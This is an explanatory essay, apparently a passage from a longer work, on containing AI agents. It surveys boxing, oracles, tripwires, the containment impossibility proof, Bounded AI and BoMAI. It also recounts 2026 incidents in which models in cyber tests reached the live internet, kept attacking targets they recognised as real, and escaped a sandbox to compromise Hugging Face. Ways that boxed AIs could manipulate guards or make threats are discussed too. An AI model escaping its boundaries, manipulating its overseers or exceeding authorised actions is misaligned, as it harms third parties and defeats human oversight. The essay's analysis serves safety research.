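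The method comes from databases, where engineers divide a long task into short transactions and pair each with another that compensates for it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for AI agents, SagaLLM, for asking a language model to find the compensating actions, because the model may invent one that doesn't work. The objection is stronger if the model is misaligned, since it could deliberately choose an action that doesn't repair the harm. An operator who wants to count on compensation when bounding the worst an agent can do should define the compensating action for each tool beforehand and keep the authority to run it.

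*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier sessions, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any form of rollback. It also notes that payments and messages often can't be literally undone, because the agent doesn't own the systems that received them. Reading a secret such as a password can't be undone either, so YoloFS, which lets agents change files freely in its staging area, asks the user before an agent reads a sensitive file.

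## The view that no useful boundary can hold a very capable agent

Shields, permissions and rollback all require the designer to know which of an agent's effects to guard against. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that anyone could know this about an agent much cleverer than its designers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known version of this case in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considers a hypothetical AI "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He calls limits on what an AI can do "capability control", and restrictions on its contact with the outside world "boxing". In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that nobody could fully control an advanced AI.

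Sceptics make three arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that people act on what an agent tells them, so its words have effects outside any boundary. The second is that a designer can close only the escape routes that somebody has thought of. The third is that a boundary strict enough to be safe may leave the agent with nothing useful to do. Some researchers have also offered a mathematical proof that containment is impossible, which is a separate argument.

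### Answers that people act on

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an AI that can only answer questions, which they called an oracle. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Bostrom gave one reason in a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* Without escaping its confinement, the AI could supply the blueprint for an impressive technology with a hidden side effect, and people would build it.

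The people who act on an agent's output are part of its environment, so its reachable set includes whatever they do in response. Let *M* be the set of messages that the box lets out, and let *s*(*m*) be the state that people bring about after reading message *m*. The worst-case bound is then

*B* = max *D*(*s*(*m*)), taken over all messages *m* in *M*

A tighter box makes *M* smaller. It has no effect on what people do with the messages that remain.

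Yampolskiy suggested in 2012 that the AI should answer only yes or no. *M* then has two members for each question, and the operators can work out the bound by asking what they would do in each case. Even a single bit can be dangerous. If the question is whether a new bridge is ready to open, a false "yes" could kill people. But if the operators decide beforehand to test the bridge whatever the answer, a false "yes" does little harm. This kind of planning becomes impractical as the output gets longer. Twenty yes-or-no answers have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible sequences, and a one-megabyte blueprint is one of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible files. Nobody can plan a response to each, so people have to judge the blueprint they receive, and a clever enough AI could have designed it to pass their inspection.

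Bostrom proposed building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. He thought this would help only slightly. Oracles with the same hidden aim might settle on the same lie without communicating. The check also works best for short answers, since even honest oracles would rarely produce identical blueprints.

The people guarding the box are another weakness. Bostrom said in Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* that human beings are not secure systems. In 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began informal role-plays in which he played the boxed AI, and some of the people playing the guard agreed to let him out. The AI may also have far more time to prepare. In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million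 times more slowly. Each minute of the masters' time would give the prisoner nearly two years to come up with helpful advice that would incidentally lead to freedom.

Switching off the question-and-answer channel wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because an AI could use anything people observe about it to influence them. In his talk, Bostrom imagined an AI that pretends to malfunction so that its programmers will look inside it, then manipulates them through what they find.

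Some answers are safe to receive from an untrusted source because people can check them. If an AI names two factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to check the answer. A new drug is much harder to check, because the only sure way to rule out a side effect that appears after ten years is to wait ten years. The argument is therefore strongest for problems whose solutions people can't evaluate, which are also the problems they would most want a very capable AI to help with.

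### Escape routes that nobody thought of

Bostrom's talk also goes through a series of improvements to a box. The designers begin with a secure software environment, but human hackers find bugs in such software all the time, so an AI probably could too. The designers then unplug the network cable, but human hackers routinely get past that by tricking employees. Even with nobody to trick, the AI might communicate by moving electrical signals around its own circuits to produce radio waves.

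A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, would probably solve the last problem. But in a summary of Bostrom's chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher asks how many readers had thought of radio waves before somebody pointed them out. Designers who hadn't would have built the box without the cage, and they can't list the other things they haven't thought of.

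A system can find a route its designers overlooked without any intention to escape. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an experiment that used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best. The algorithm was searching for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One resulting circuit was in effect a radio receiver, which picked up signals from nearby computers and passed them on. The researchers had not thought of radio as part of the problem. In 2026 several AI agents gained access to the internet by routes their operators had not intended.

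A simple calculation shows why capability matters so much here. Suppose a box has *k* flaws that its designers missed, and the agent finds each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If a box has 20 flaws, an agent with a 1% chance of finding each one has about an 18% chance of getting out, while an agent with a 20% chance of finding each one has a nearly 99% chance. A long record of holding weaker agents is therefore little evidence that the same box would hold a stronger one.

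Restricting the agent's information has a similar weakness. Danaher explains that even if a designer gave an AI data only on peptide chemistry, the data could imply facts about other subjects in ways that people don't notice. In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, humans are in the AI's position. They live in a simulation on an alien computer, think much faster than the aliens, and work out the physics of the outside world from a trickle of images. The story illustrates the concern but isn't evidence of how much a real system could infer.

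Bostrom also considered tripwires, which shut the system down if it tries to break out, gains a new ability too quickly or shows suspicious changes in its internal processing. He thought they could be useful during development, but that an advanced AI might get around them in a way the designers had not anticipated. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, describes a review by Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to cutting the power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Bostrom answered in his talk that people may have come to depend on the system, and that an intelligent adversary can anticipate the threat and plan around it. Cutting the power also does nothing about a harmful device that people have already built.

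A gateway that refuses everything its rules don't permit can stop attacks that nobody has imagined, but only if they pass through it. A radio signal from the machine would bypass it, so the designer still has to know every way the machine can affect the world. Designers of the world models in Guaranteed Safe AI have the same problem.

Defenders can also use AI to search for flaws, and can fix the ones they find before deploying an agent. The strength of the argument from unforeseen routes therefore depends on how capable the agent is relative to the people and programs testing its box. The argument is much weaker for an agent roughly as capable as its testers than for the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind.

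### A box too tight to use

An AI sealed in a Faraday cage with no means of communication would avoid most of these problems, but *Superintelligence 13* notes that an AI has to interact with the world to be useful, and that small interactions are hard to eliminate. According to Danaher, Bostrom sees a dilemma in "stunting" an AI, which means giving it slow hardware, little memory or limited data. If its designers stunt it too much, it is just another piece of dumb software, and if they stunt it too little, it can overcome its handicaps.

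A discussion below *Superintelligence 13* shows how hard it may be to find a middle course. One commenter proposed a household robot that its designers would keep ignorant of computers, weapons, genetics and other subjects. The commenter argued that if it escaped, even a moderately superintelligent version would need several weeks to learn to hack. Another replied that understanding structure is probably an essential part of general intelligence, so it might be impossible to keep such a mind from learning to program.

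Even a suitable box can slow developers down, and some may not accept the delays even if a rival does. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, thought the measures others had proposed were too burdensome for competing developers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Danaher adds that developers who keep setting off tripwires may lose patience and weaken them.

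Unlike the other two arguments, this one depends on how useful and how safe an agent would be under different boundaries. Loosening a boundary usually makes an agent more useful but raises the worst-case bound, and the sceptics claim that for a very capable agent no setting is both useful enough and safe enough. None of these writers measured either quantity. Babcock and colleagues themselves argued that less burdensome measures could still reduce the risk. *Superintelligence 13* also says the pessimism may be excessive, because a controlled AI could be almost as useful as one that shared its operators' goals if people dealt with it in the right way.

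### A proof that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues for this view mathematically. It defines a superintelligent machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a test, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always correctly determines whether running program *R* on input *D* would harm humans. The paper proves that no such test exists.

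The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program *Q* that reads the code of any program, uses the algorithm to check whether that program would stop when given its own code, and then does the opposite. When given its own code, *Q* would stop exactly when the algorithm determined that it would not, so the algorithm would be wrong about *Q*.

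Alfonseca and colleagues turn a test for harm into a test for halting. They take any program *T* with any input *I*, and build a new program called HaltHarm:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. When *T* stops, run HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.

*T* runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone by itself, so HaltHarm is harmful if *T* stops on *I* and harmless if *T* runs forever. Anyone with a perfect test for harm could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether *T* stops, for any *T* and *I*. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there can be no perfect test for harm.

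For example, suppose *T* checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To classify HaltHarm correctly, the test would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could simulate any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that its available operations include HarmHumans. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, as saying that the containment algorithm is in effect "unusable".

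### Proofs about particular programs

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a rebuttal from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, argues mainly that the theorem rules out a test that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

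Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this, so they assumed that a superintelligence could run arbitrary programs. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that can't. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about alignment. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but developers could assemble systems from a finite set of operations that they have already proved to be aligned. The developers would also require every such system to stop after a finite number of steps.

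The theorem is even less of a problem for the methods in earlier sections, because they don't need a perfect test. Containment, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, requires permitting everything harmless as well as blocking everything harmful. An operator can give up the first requirement, for example by blocking any action that a checker has not cleared within a minute. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that the designer has failed to remove HarmHumans from the program. If the designer does remove it, HaltHarm is harmless for every *T*, and nobody has to work out whether *T* stops. Likewise, the refund agent's model could run any computation without affecting the limit on what it can pay out.

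Checking a particular system can still be extremely difficult. A closed, deterministic machine with *n* bits of memory has 2*ⁿ* possible states, so within 2*ⁿ* steps it either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever. Its behavior is therefore decidable in principle, but with only 300 bits it has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers have to design a system so that they can prove things about it without checking every state, and even this takes a lot of work. The original proof for the seL4 microkernel, done without AI, took about 20 person-years and covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

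Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver problem, which is to find the simple computing machine with a given number of internal states that writes the most symbols before stopping. The problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it for every number of states. People can still solve it for particular numbers, but adding one state can make it vastly harder. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians had the answer only for machines with fewer than five states. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The best machine, which two researchers had found in 1989, runs for 47,176,870 steps. The record six-state machine that Alfonseca and colleagues cite runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

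They also concede that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that could be arbitrarily small but never zero. Many operators would accept such an error rate. The theorem is best read as an argument against expecting a universal safety test, and it gives little reason to think that a secure box is impossible.

This reply doesn't affect the argument that output is an effect, because that argument doesn't depend on computability. If people build whatever the AI designs, some blueprint may be the equivalent of HarmHumans, and the environment's designer can't remove it without also stopping the AI from supplying blueprints. CSER accepts that an AI may have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice, even if computability theory doesn't rule out predicting them.

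The argument from unforeseen routes is only partly right. A proof can rule out every route through a program's code, including routes nobody has imagined, but it doesn't cover the hardware, which can emit radio waves. The two sides also disagree about usefulness, and neither offers a test case. Alfonseca and colleagues say that an AI capable of helping with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be restricted enough to verify. CSER replies that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, so solving them shouldn't require an AI that runs arbitrary programs.

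### Containment as a temporary measure

On Bostrom's view, containment can supplement alignment but can't replace it. He told Popular Science that limits could be useful in the early stages of developing a superintelligence, but that nobody should expect to keep one bottled up "forever, or even for a short time". *Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading group, says he sees capability control as a short-term measure, because developers will at some point have to choose their AI's goals. In his talk he said the answer was to make an AI that shares human values, so that it would be safe even after it escaped.

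Competition is another reason. *Superintelligence 13* compares containment to slowing down AI research, which gives people time to find a better solution but doesn't provide one. Meanwhile, somebody less careful may build an unrestricted AI that could overtake the contained one.

Yampolskiy drew a different lesson in 2012, when he wrote that nobody should let an AI out of its box under any circumstances. His later paper with Babcock and Kramár is more practical. They wanted researchers to develop containment early, while mistakes were still tolerable, and to use it partly to keep an AI from tampering with the tests people run on it. Even if a box could not hold a superintelligence, it may hold weaker predecessors long enough for researchers to study them.

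Bostrom also considered arranging the AI's surroundings so that cooperating would be in its interest. In one scheme, the AI's only goal is to receive secret numbers, or tokens, and its operators hand them over one at a time as long as it behaves. The first token gives it 99% of the most satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, cooperating carries a risk of less than 1%, and an AI that loses one token gets no more. Then, as a share of the maximum satisfaction, misbehaving is worth at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 and cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the AI does slightly better by cooperating.

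Bostrom doubted that the token scheme would be reliable. The AI might come to distrust the people who hold the tokens, or worry that somebody else will replace those people, and take dangerous precautions. The scheme also doesn't limit the worst case, because it restrains only an AI that wants the tokens, and the designers would first have to make sure that the AI wants them.

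## The view that limits on the environment need limits on the agent

The sceptics' arguments are strongest against an agent that is much cleverer than the people who built its box and wants to get out. Some researchers accept this and conclude that nobody should rely on a box to hold such an agent. They still think a box can work if the agent is too weak to escape or has too little reason to try, so a designer has to plan the agent and its environment together.

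The earlier calculation about a box with *k* missed flaws needs one more term to express this. If the agent looks for flaws with probability *q*, and would then find each one with probability *p*, its chance of getting out is

*q* × (1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

Better engineering reduces *k*. A weaker agent has a lower *p*, and an agent with nothing to gain outside has a lower *q*. In the earlier example with 20 flaws and a *p* of 20%, an agent that looks for flaws one time in a hundred has about a 1% chance of getting out, compared with nearly 99% for one that always looks. The drawback is that *p* and *q* depend on the agent, so somebody has to show that this particular agent is weak or unmotivated. The refund agent's bound didn't require this because it held for every policy.

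### Bounded AI

The researcher Mateusz Bagiński's 2025 proposal for what he calls Bounded AI focuses on keeping the AI weak. He starts by supposing that neither a pause in AI development nor a solution to alignment will arrive in time, and asks what options would be left.

Bagiński imagines a space with one dimension for each capability, such as chemistry, programming or persuasion, and each AI system as a point in it. Systems beyond one threshold can deliver a large share of the benefits people hope to get from superintelligence. Systems beyond a second threshold can cause a catastrophe that nobody could interrupt. He calls the region between the two thresholds the Goldilocks zone. Systems there would be very strong in a few dimensions and fairly weak in the rest. He conjectures that a useful zone exists, but this could easily be false. If all capabilities rose together, any system good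 enough at medicine would also be good enough at hacking, and the zone would be empty.

To show that a system is bounded, its developer would fill in a grid with four cells. The grid separates effects inside the system's domain from effects outside it, and for each it asks how far the effects are limited and whether people can interrupt them. For a system that designs drugs, the entries might be:

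| | Limit on effects | Means of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Inside drug design | Chemists test every compound before any patient takes it | Staff can cancel a compound at any stage |
| Outside drug design | The system outputs only molecular structures and has no network connection | Staff can switch the system off without stopping anything else |

The system counts as bounded if the four entries are enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. The limits outside the domain should be stricter, because the developer has less control there. Where the limits are uncertain, the developer has to rely more on interruption. Interruption works only if people notice the harm before it becomes unacceptable, which may happen with a drug that has early side effects but not with a leaked password.

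Bagiński excludes high-risk domains that people understand too poorly to fill in the grid. One of his examples is automated AI safety research, although he thinks a system might do parts of it whose results people can check.

Bagiński's example of a system already in the zone is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It is very useful to biologists. It outputs the positions of atoms and has no skill at persuasion or hacking, so an ordinary boundary is enough to hold it. Somebody could still misuse its predictions, and he claims only that AlphaFold won't cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

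He applies the grid to the whole system, since a model's capabilities can grow when a developer gives it tools and shrink when a monitor checks its reasoning. But restrictions that a developer adds after training work only if the model is too weak to get around them. He discusses an odd proposal, not necessarily a serious one, that shows how the two kinds of limit could fit together. A scientist AI would know only Sumerian, and a second AI would give it only texts about its narrow field, such as medicine design. If the scientist AI escaped, it would have trouble talking to anyone.

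### Tool AI and its critics

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a simpler restriction in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expected advanced AI to be an agent that pursues goals in the world on its own. Karnofsky thought a "tool" was more likely. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Tool AI would do the same for much harder questions, and would have large effects only through people who knew what they were doing when they acted on its advice.

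Restricting a system to answering questions removes its direct actions but not the danger from answers that people act on. Critics also doubted that such a system would remain a tool. Acting in the world helps with almost any goal, so a capable system trying to fulfill its user's request would have a reason to become more like an agent. Its owners would also have a reason to make it more like one, because waiting for a person at every step slows it down.

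Bagiński instead proposes letting the system act, but only within a narrow domain, so that its owners lose less by keeping to the restriction. He says this reduces both problems considerably without eliminating either.

The harder objection is that general ability may not divide so neatly into separate skills. In early 2025, Bagiński could point to OpenAI's o1, which answered PhD-level questions but could not play perfect tic-tac-toe, even after somebody explained how. He also noted that people can have dyslexia without any effect on their general intelligence. He conceded that nobody knew how long AI models' abilities would remain so uneven.

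More recent evidence supports the critics. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its most capable models outperformed sophisticated protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell, even though Anthropic had not trained its models for the task. So a general model can acquire specialist skills, including dangerous ones, as a by-product of becoming better at reasoning.

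A developer could still create the split deliberately, and Bagiński suggests training a drug-research model without the knowledge of politics and society that would help it manipulate people. That might work for systems like AlphaFold, but it is much less clear that it would work for a general assistant, whose customers want the same system to write code, read contracts and negotiate with suppliers.

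Even if bounded systems are possible, competitors may build unbounded ones. Bagiński agrees that the largest AI companies aren't interested in systems that are safe because they are limited. He hopes that a working alternative would make the race to general AI look less necessary, and suggests that governments could require limits on capability in high-risk uses. One commenter replied that a world reasonable enough to stop there would not be rushing ahead, and that many groups would soon be able to build something dangerous. The commenter thought a bounded system should instead aim at a "pivotal act", a single intervention large enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Bagiński answered that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are already in use, and agreed that he had in mind something like a pivotal act. But a system able to stop every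 competitor would need a great deal of power, and would be hard to keep in the Goldilocks zone.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to make a very capable agent safe by removing its reason to escape. If an agent that learns to maximise a numerical reward could take control of the world, it could set its own reward to the maximum forever. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is meant to make that plan worthless to the agent.

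The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. The agent's work is divided into episodes, each with a fixed number of steps, *m*. When the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step has a reward of 0. The agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

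*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ

where the sum covers only the present episode.

Suppose an episode has 10 steps, and honest work earns 0.7 at each. After step 4, the agent sees a way to persuade the operator to leave and set up a scheme that would bring the full reward of 10 in each of the next 1,000 episodes. The choice looks like this:

| Plan | Reward in this episode | Reward in this and the next 1,000 episodes |
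|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 7 | 7,007 |
| Send the operator out | 2.8 | 10,002.8 |

BoMAI keeps working because it chooses actions only by the middle column, whereas an agent that chose by the last column would send the operator out. The room and the short horizon depend on each other. An agent with the same horizon and an internet connection might seize control of its reward in the middle of an episode, and an agent with a longer horizon could use the operator to act for it outside the room.

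### What the proof requires

This argument assumes that the agent understands its situation, but BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise. One hypothesis is that its reward is the number the operator types. Another is that its reward is the number that ends up in the computer's memory, in which case it might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well.

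Cohen and colleagues break the tie with a penalty on memory. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts what the agent will observe. It may use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its initial weight is proportional to

*β*^ℓ

where *β* is between 0 and 1. A program must output an episode's rewards before the episode is over. To predict that some later event outside will change them, it has to work out that event during the episode, which should take extra memory. If *β* is 1/2 and the tampering hypothesis needs ten extra cells, it starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Experience that fits both equally well never changes that ratio, and BoMAI plans with only the single most probable hypothesis.

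BoMAI also has a human mentor, who sometimes takes over for a whole episode. Like the agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed, it eventually does at least about as well as its mentor and almost never needs help. A hypothesis is "benign" if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on anything the agent causes outside the room during that episode. The safety theorem is that the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign hypotheses approaches 1 as *β* approaches zero.

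These results assume that the hypotheses the agent considers include the truth about the environment and about how the mentor behaves. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that is not benign uses more memory than the true one.

The extended version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), includes a small check of the memory assumption. Across ten simulated tasks, successful agents generally used larger neural networks where the environment was larger. But two versions of a walking task with equally large environments had networks 400 and 1,600 units wide, so the task's difficulty evidently matters too. Cohen and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no data of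 that kind.

The requirement that the truth be on the list also makes the algorithm impossible to run. To be sure of including the truth, the designers might have to list every process a computer could simulate, and BoMAI would then have to simulate the whole world alongside a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare their design to minimax, an exhaustive method of choosing moves in a game, which was impractical for difficult games but came before programs that play them well.

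The guarantee also sets no limit on how long "eventually" takes. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge. But a present-day language model is trained on much of the internet before it gets its first task, so it would learn about the outside world first.

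Even a perfectly unambitious agent has a reason to be convincing, but it has a reason to be correct only if the operator can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues don't regard this as dangerous, because people can discover a faulty answer and try again, for example by asking the agent in a new episode for the best argument against its own proposal. Their argument is fair if people discover the fault in time, but they may not with something like a new drug.

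Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. But it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by going home and not acting on what it said. They therefore think the agent would struggle to make a credible threat.

An agent with goals outside the room could still try to persuade the operator, and losing 4.2 points of reward would hardly deter it. The design therefore gives no worst-case bound like the one for the refund agent. To use the design with a trained model, a developer would have to show by other means that the model's goals are limited to the present episode.

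### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether to release Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic later said the model's blast radius was "deemed too high to ship". In the same account, Anthropic says that limits on an agent's environment can justify deploying very capable models, but that the model's capability remains an important part of the risk.

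Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April 7 announcement, gives misuse as the main concern. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, which is another sign that useful capabilities are hard to separate from dangerous ones.

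The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, on its own, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine. Many sandboxes rely on the kernel to contain the programs they run, so an agent with this skill has a much higher *p* than its predecessors.

In the system card quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but says it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it has released. Both can be true because risk also depends on how much damage a model could do. If a new model is half as likely to misbehave as its predecessor but could do ten times the damage, the expected harm is five times as great.

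Anthropic gave access to a restricted group instead. The 12 launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software were also admitted. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. This limited who could direct the agent and gave defenders time to repair the environment before models with similar skills became common. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on June 2 that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and announced that access was being extended to about 150 more organisations.

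A week later Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Separate AI systems called classifiers decide which requests to hand over. Approved partners could use the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. So Anthropic had built a weaker system for the public around a model that had not itself become weaker in the nine weeks since April.

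Three days after the release, Anthropic disabled both versions for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a US export control directive had required the company to block foreign nationals' access. The government relaxed the controls at the end of June, and Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

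Anthropic still keeps the two versions separate. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), Fable 5.2 is available to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Access to the least restricted models has therefore widened from invited partners to an application process, but is still not open to the public.

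The classifiers determine how much the public version's limits reduce the danger. In Anthropic's tests, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. In a separate exercise, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on any request, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

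Anthropic built these classifiers mainly to stop people from misusing the model. A model that began hacking on its own initiative, halfway through an ordinary programming job, would test them in a different way. The underlying model still has the skills, so the worst case for Fable includes whatever it could do if the classifiers failed.

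## Do boundaries hold in practice?

A worst-case bound depends on the boundary that enforces it. If the environment carries out actions that its designer thought impossible, the reachable set is larger than calculated, and the true worst case may be far worse. In 2026 several AI companies discovered that this had happened to them, mostly in tests of their models' hacking ability. Such tests strain a boundary unusually hard because the operator tells a capable agent to break into something and turns off many of the safeguards that customers' agents have.

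In some of these incidents the boundary was misplaced, so it was never where its designers thought it was. In others it was in the right place but broke, and an agent got through. Misplaced boundaries mostly show that the people who set them up made mistakes. Only broken boundaries test the sceptics' claim that a capable agent will escape any environment its designers build.

### Misplaced boundaries

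Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company and its partner, Irregular, wrongly believed that Claude had no internet access. Three Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations, in one case reaching several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of the incidents, and then contacted the organisations.

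Without the boundary, the outcome depended on the model. All three models had been told they were in a simulation. The oldest recognised that its target was real and carried on. Another saw signs of the real internet but decided it was in a simulation after all. The newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by the newest model's behaviour, but a worst-case bound is meant to keep the operator from having to depend on such differences.

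Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, led to these incidents. That rate doesn't measure how strong the boundary was, because where the connection was open, the agent had no boundary to break. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the review also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September after widening its search to 481 million transcripts. The wider search found no others.

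Google had a similar failure when its Gemini model attacked some websites. In a footnote to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes that an outside vendor's test environment turned out to have direct internet access, as in Anthropic's case. He says this is not technically the defeat of a sandbox, though in a way it is worse.

In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, but no barrier enforced the limit on what it should do there, and the model broke that limit. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after these incidents and resumed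 them under stricter rules.

A boundary can also be misplaced when every component works as its designers intended. The file leak from Claude Cowork went through the address of Anthropic's own servers, which the product can't run without and which also store files for other customers. That is why Anthropic now counts an approved address as a grant of every function available there. If *F*(*d*) is the set of functions that destination *d* offers, a list of approved destinations permits

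*A* = *F*(*d*₁) ∪ *F*(*d*₂) ∪ … ∪ *F*(*d*ₙ)

An agent that can reach ten approved addresses with 50 functions each can take 500 actions, and the number grows whenever a site's owner adds a feature, even if the operator changes nothing. Anthropic fixed its own case by accepting only requests that belong to the current Cowork session. An operator usually can't do the same for a site that somebody else runs.

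Boundaries can also start too late. Anthropic fixed three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's own files take effect before the developer had agreed to trust the project, even though the trust prompt itself worked.

Checking for these mistakes takes fairly little effort. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check the environment's settings before each evaluation. The testers should also have the model search for weaknesses, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also wants instructions to read "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The preferred wording still holds if somebody has left a connection open, although it doesn't enforce a boundary.

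### Boundaries that broke

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had reached the internet from an environment it had believed was isolated and had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models obtained credentials and some private data, and also compromised OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI stopped the tests and began rebuilding its isolation measures.

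OpenAI's failure was of a different kind from Anthropic's and much larger in scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, say that about 1,200 agents were involved, all of which should have been working separately, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later raised the number of compromised services to four, according to Alspach (2026) in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*.

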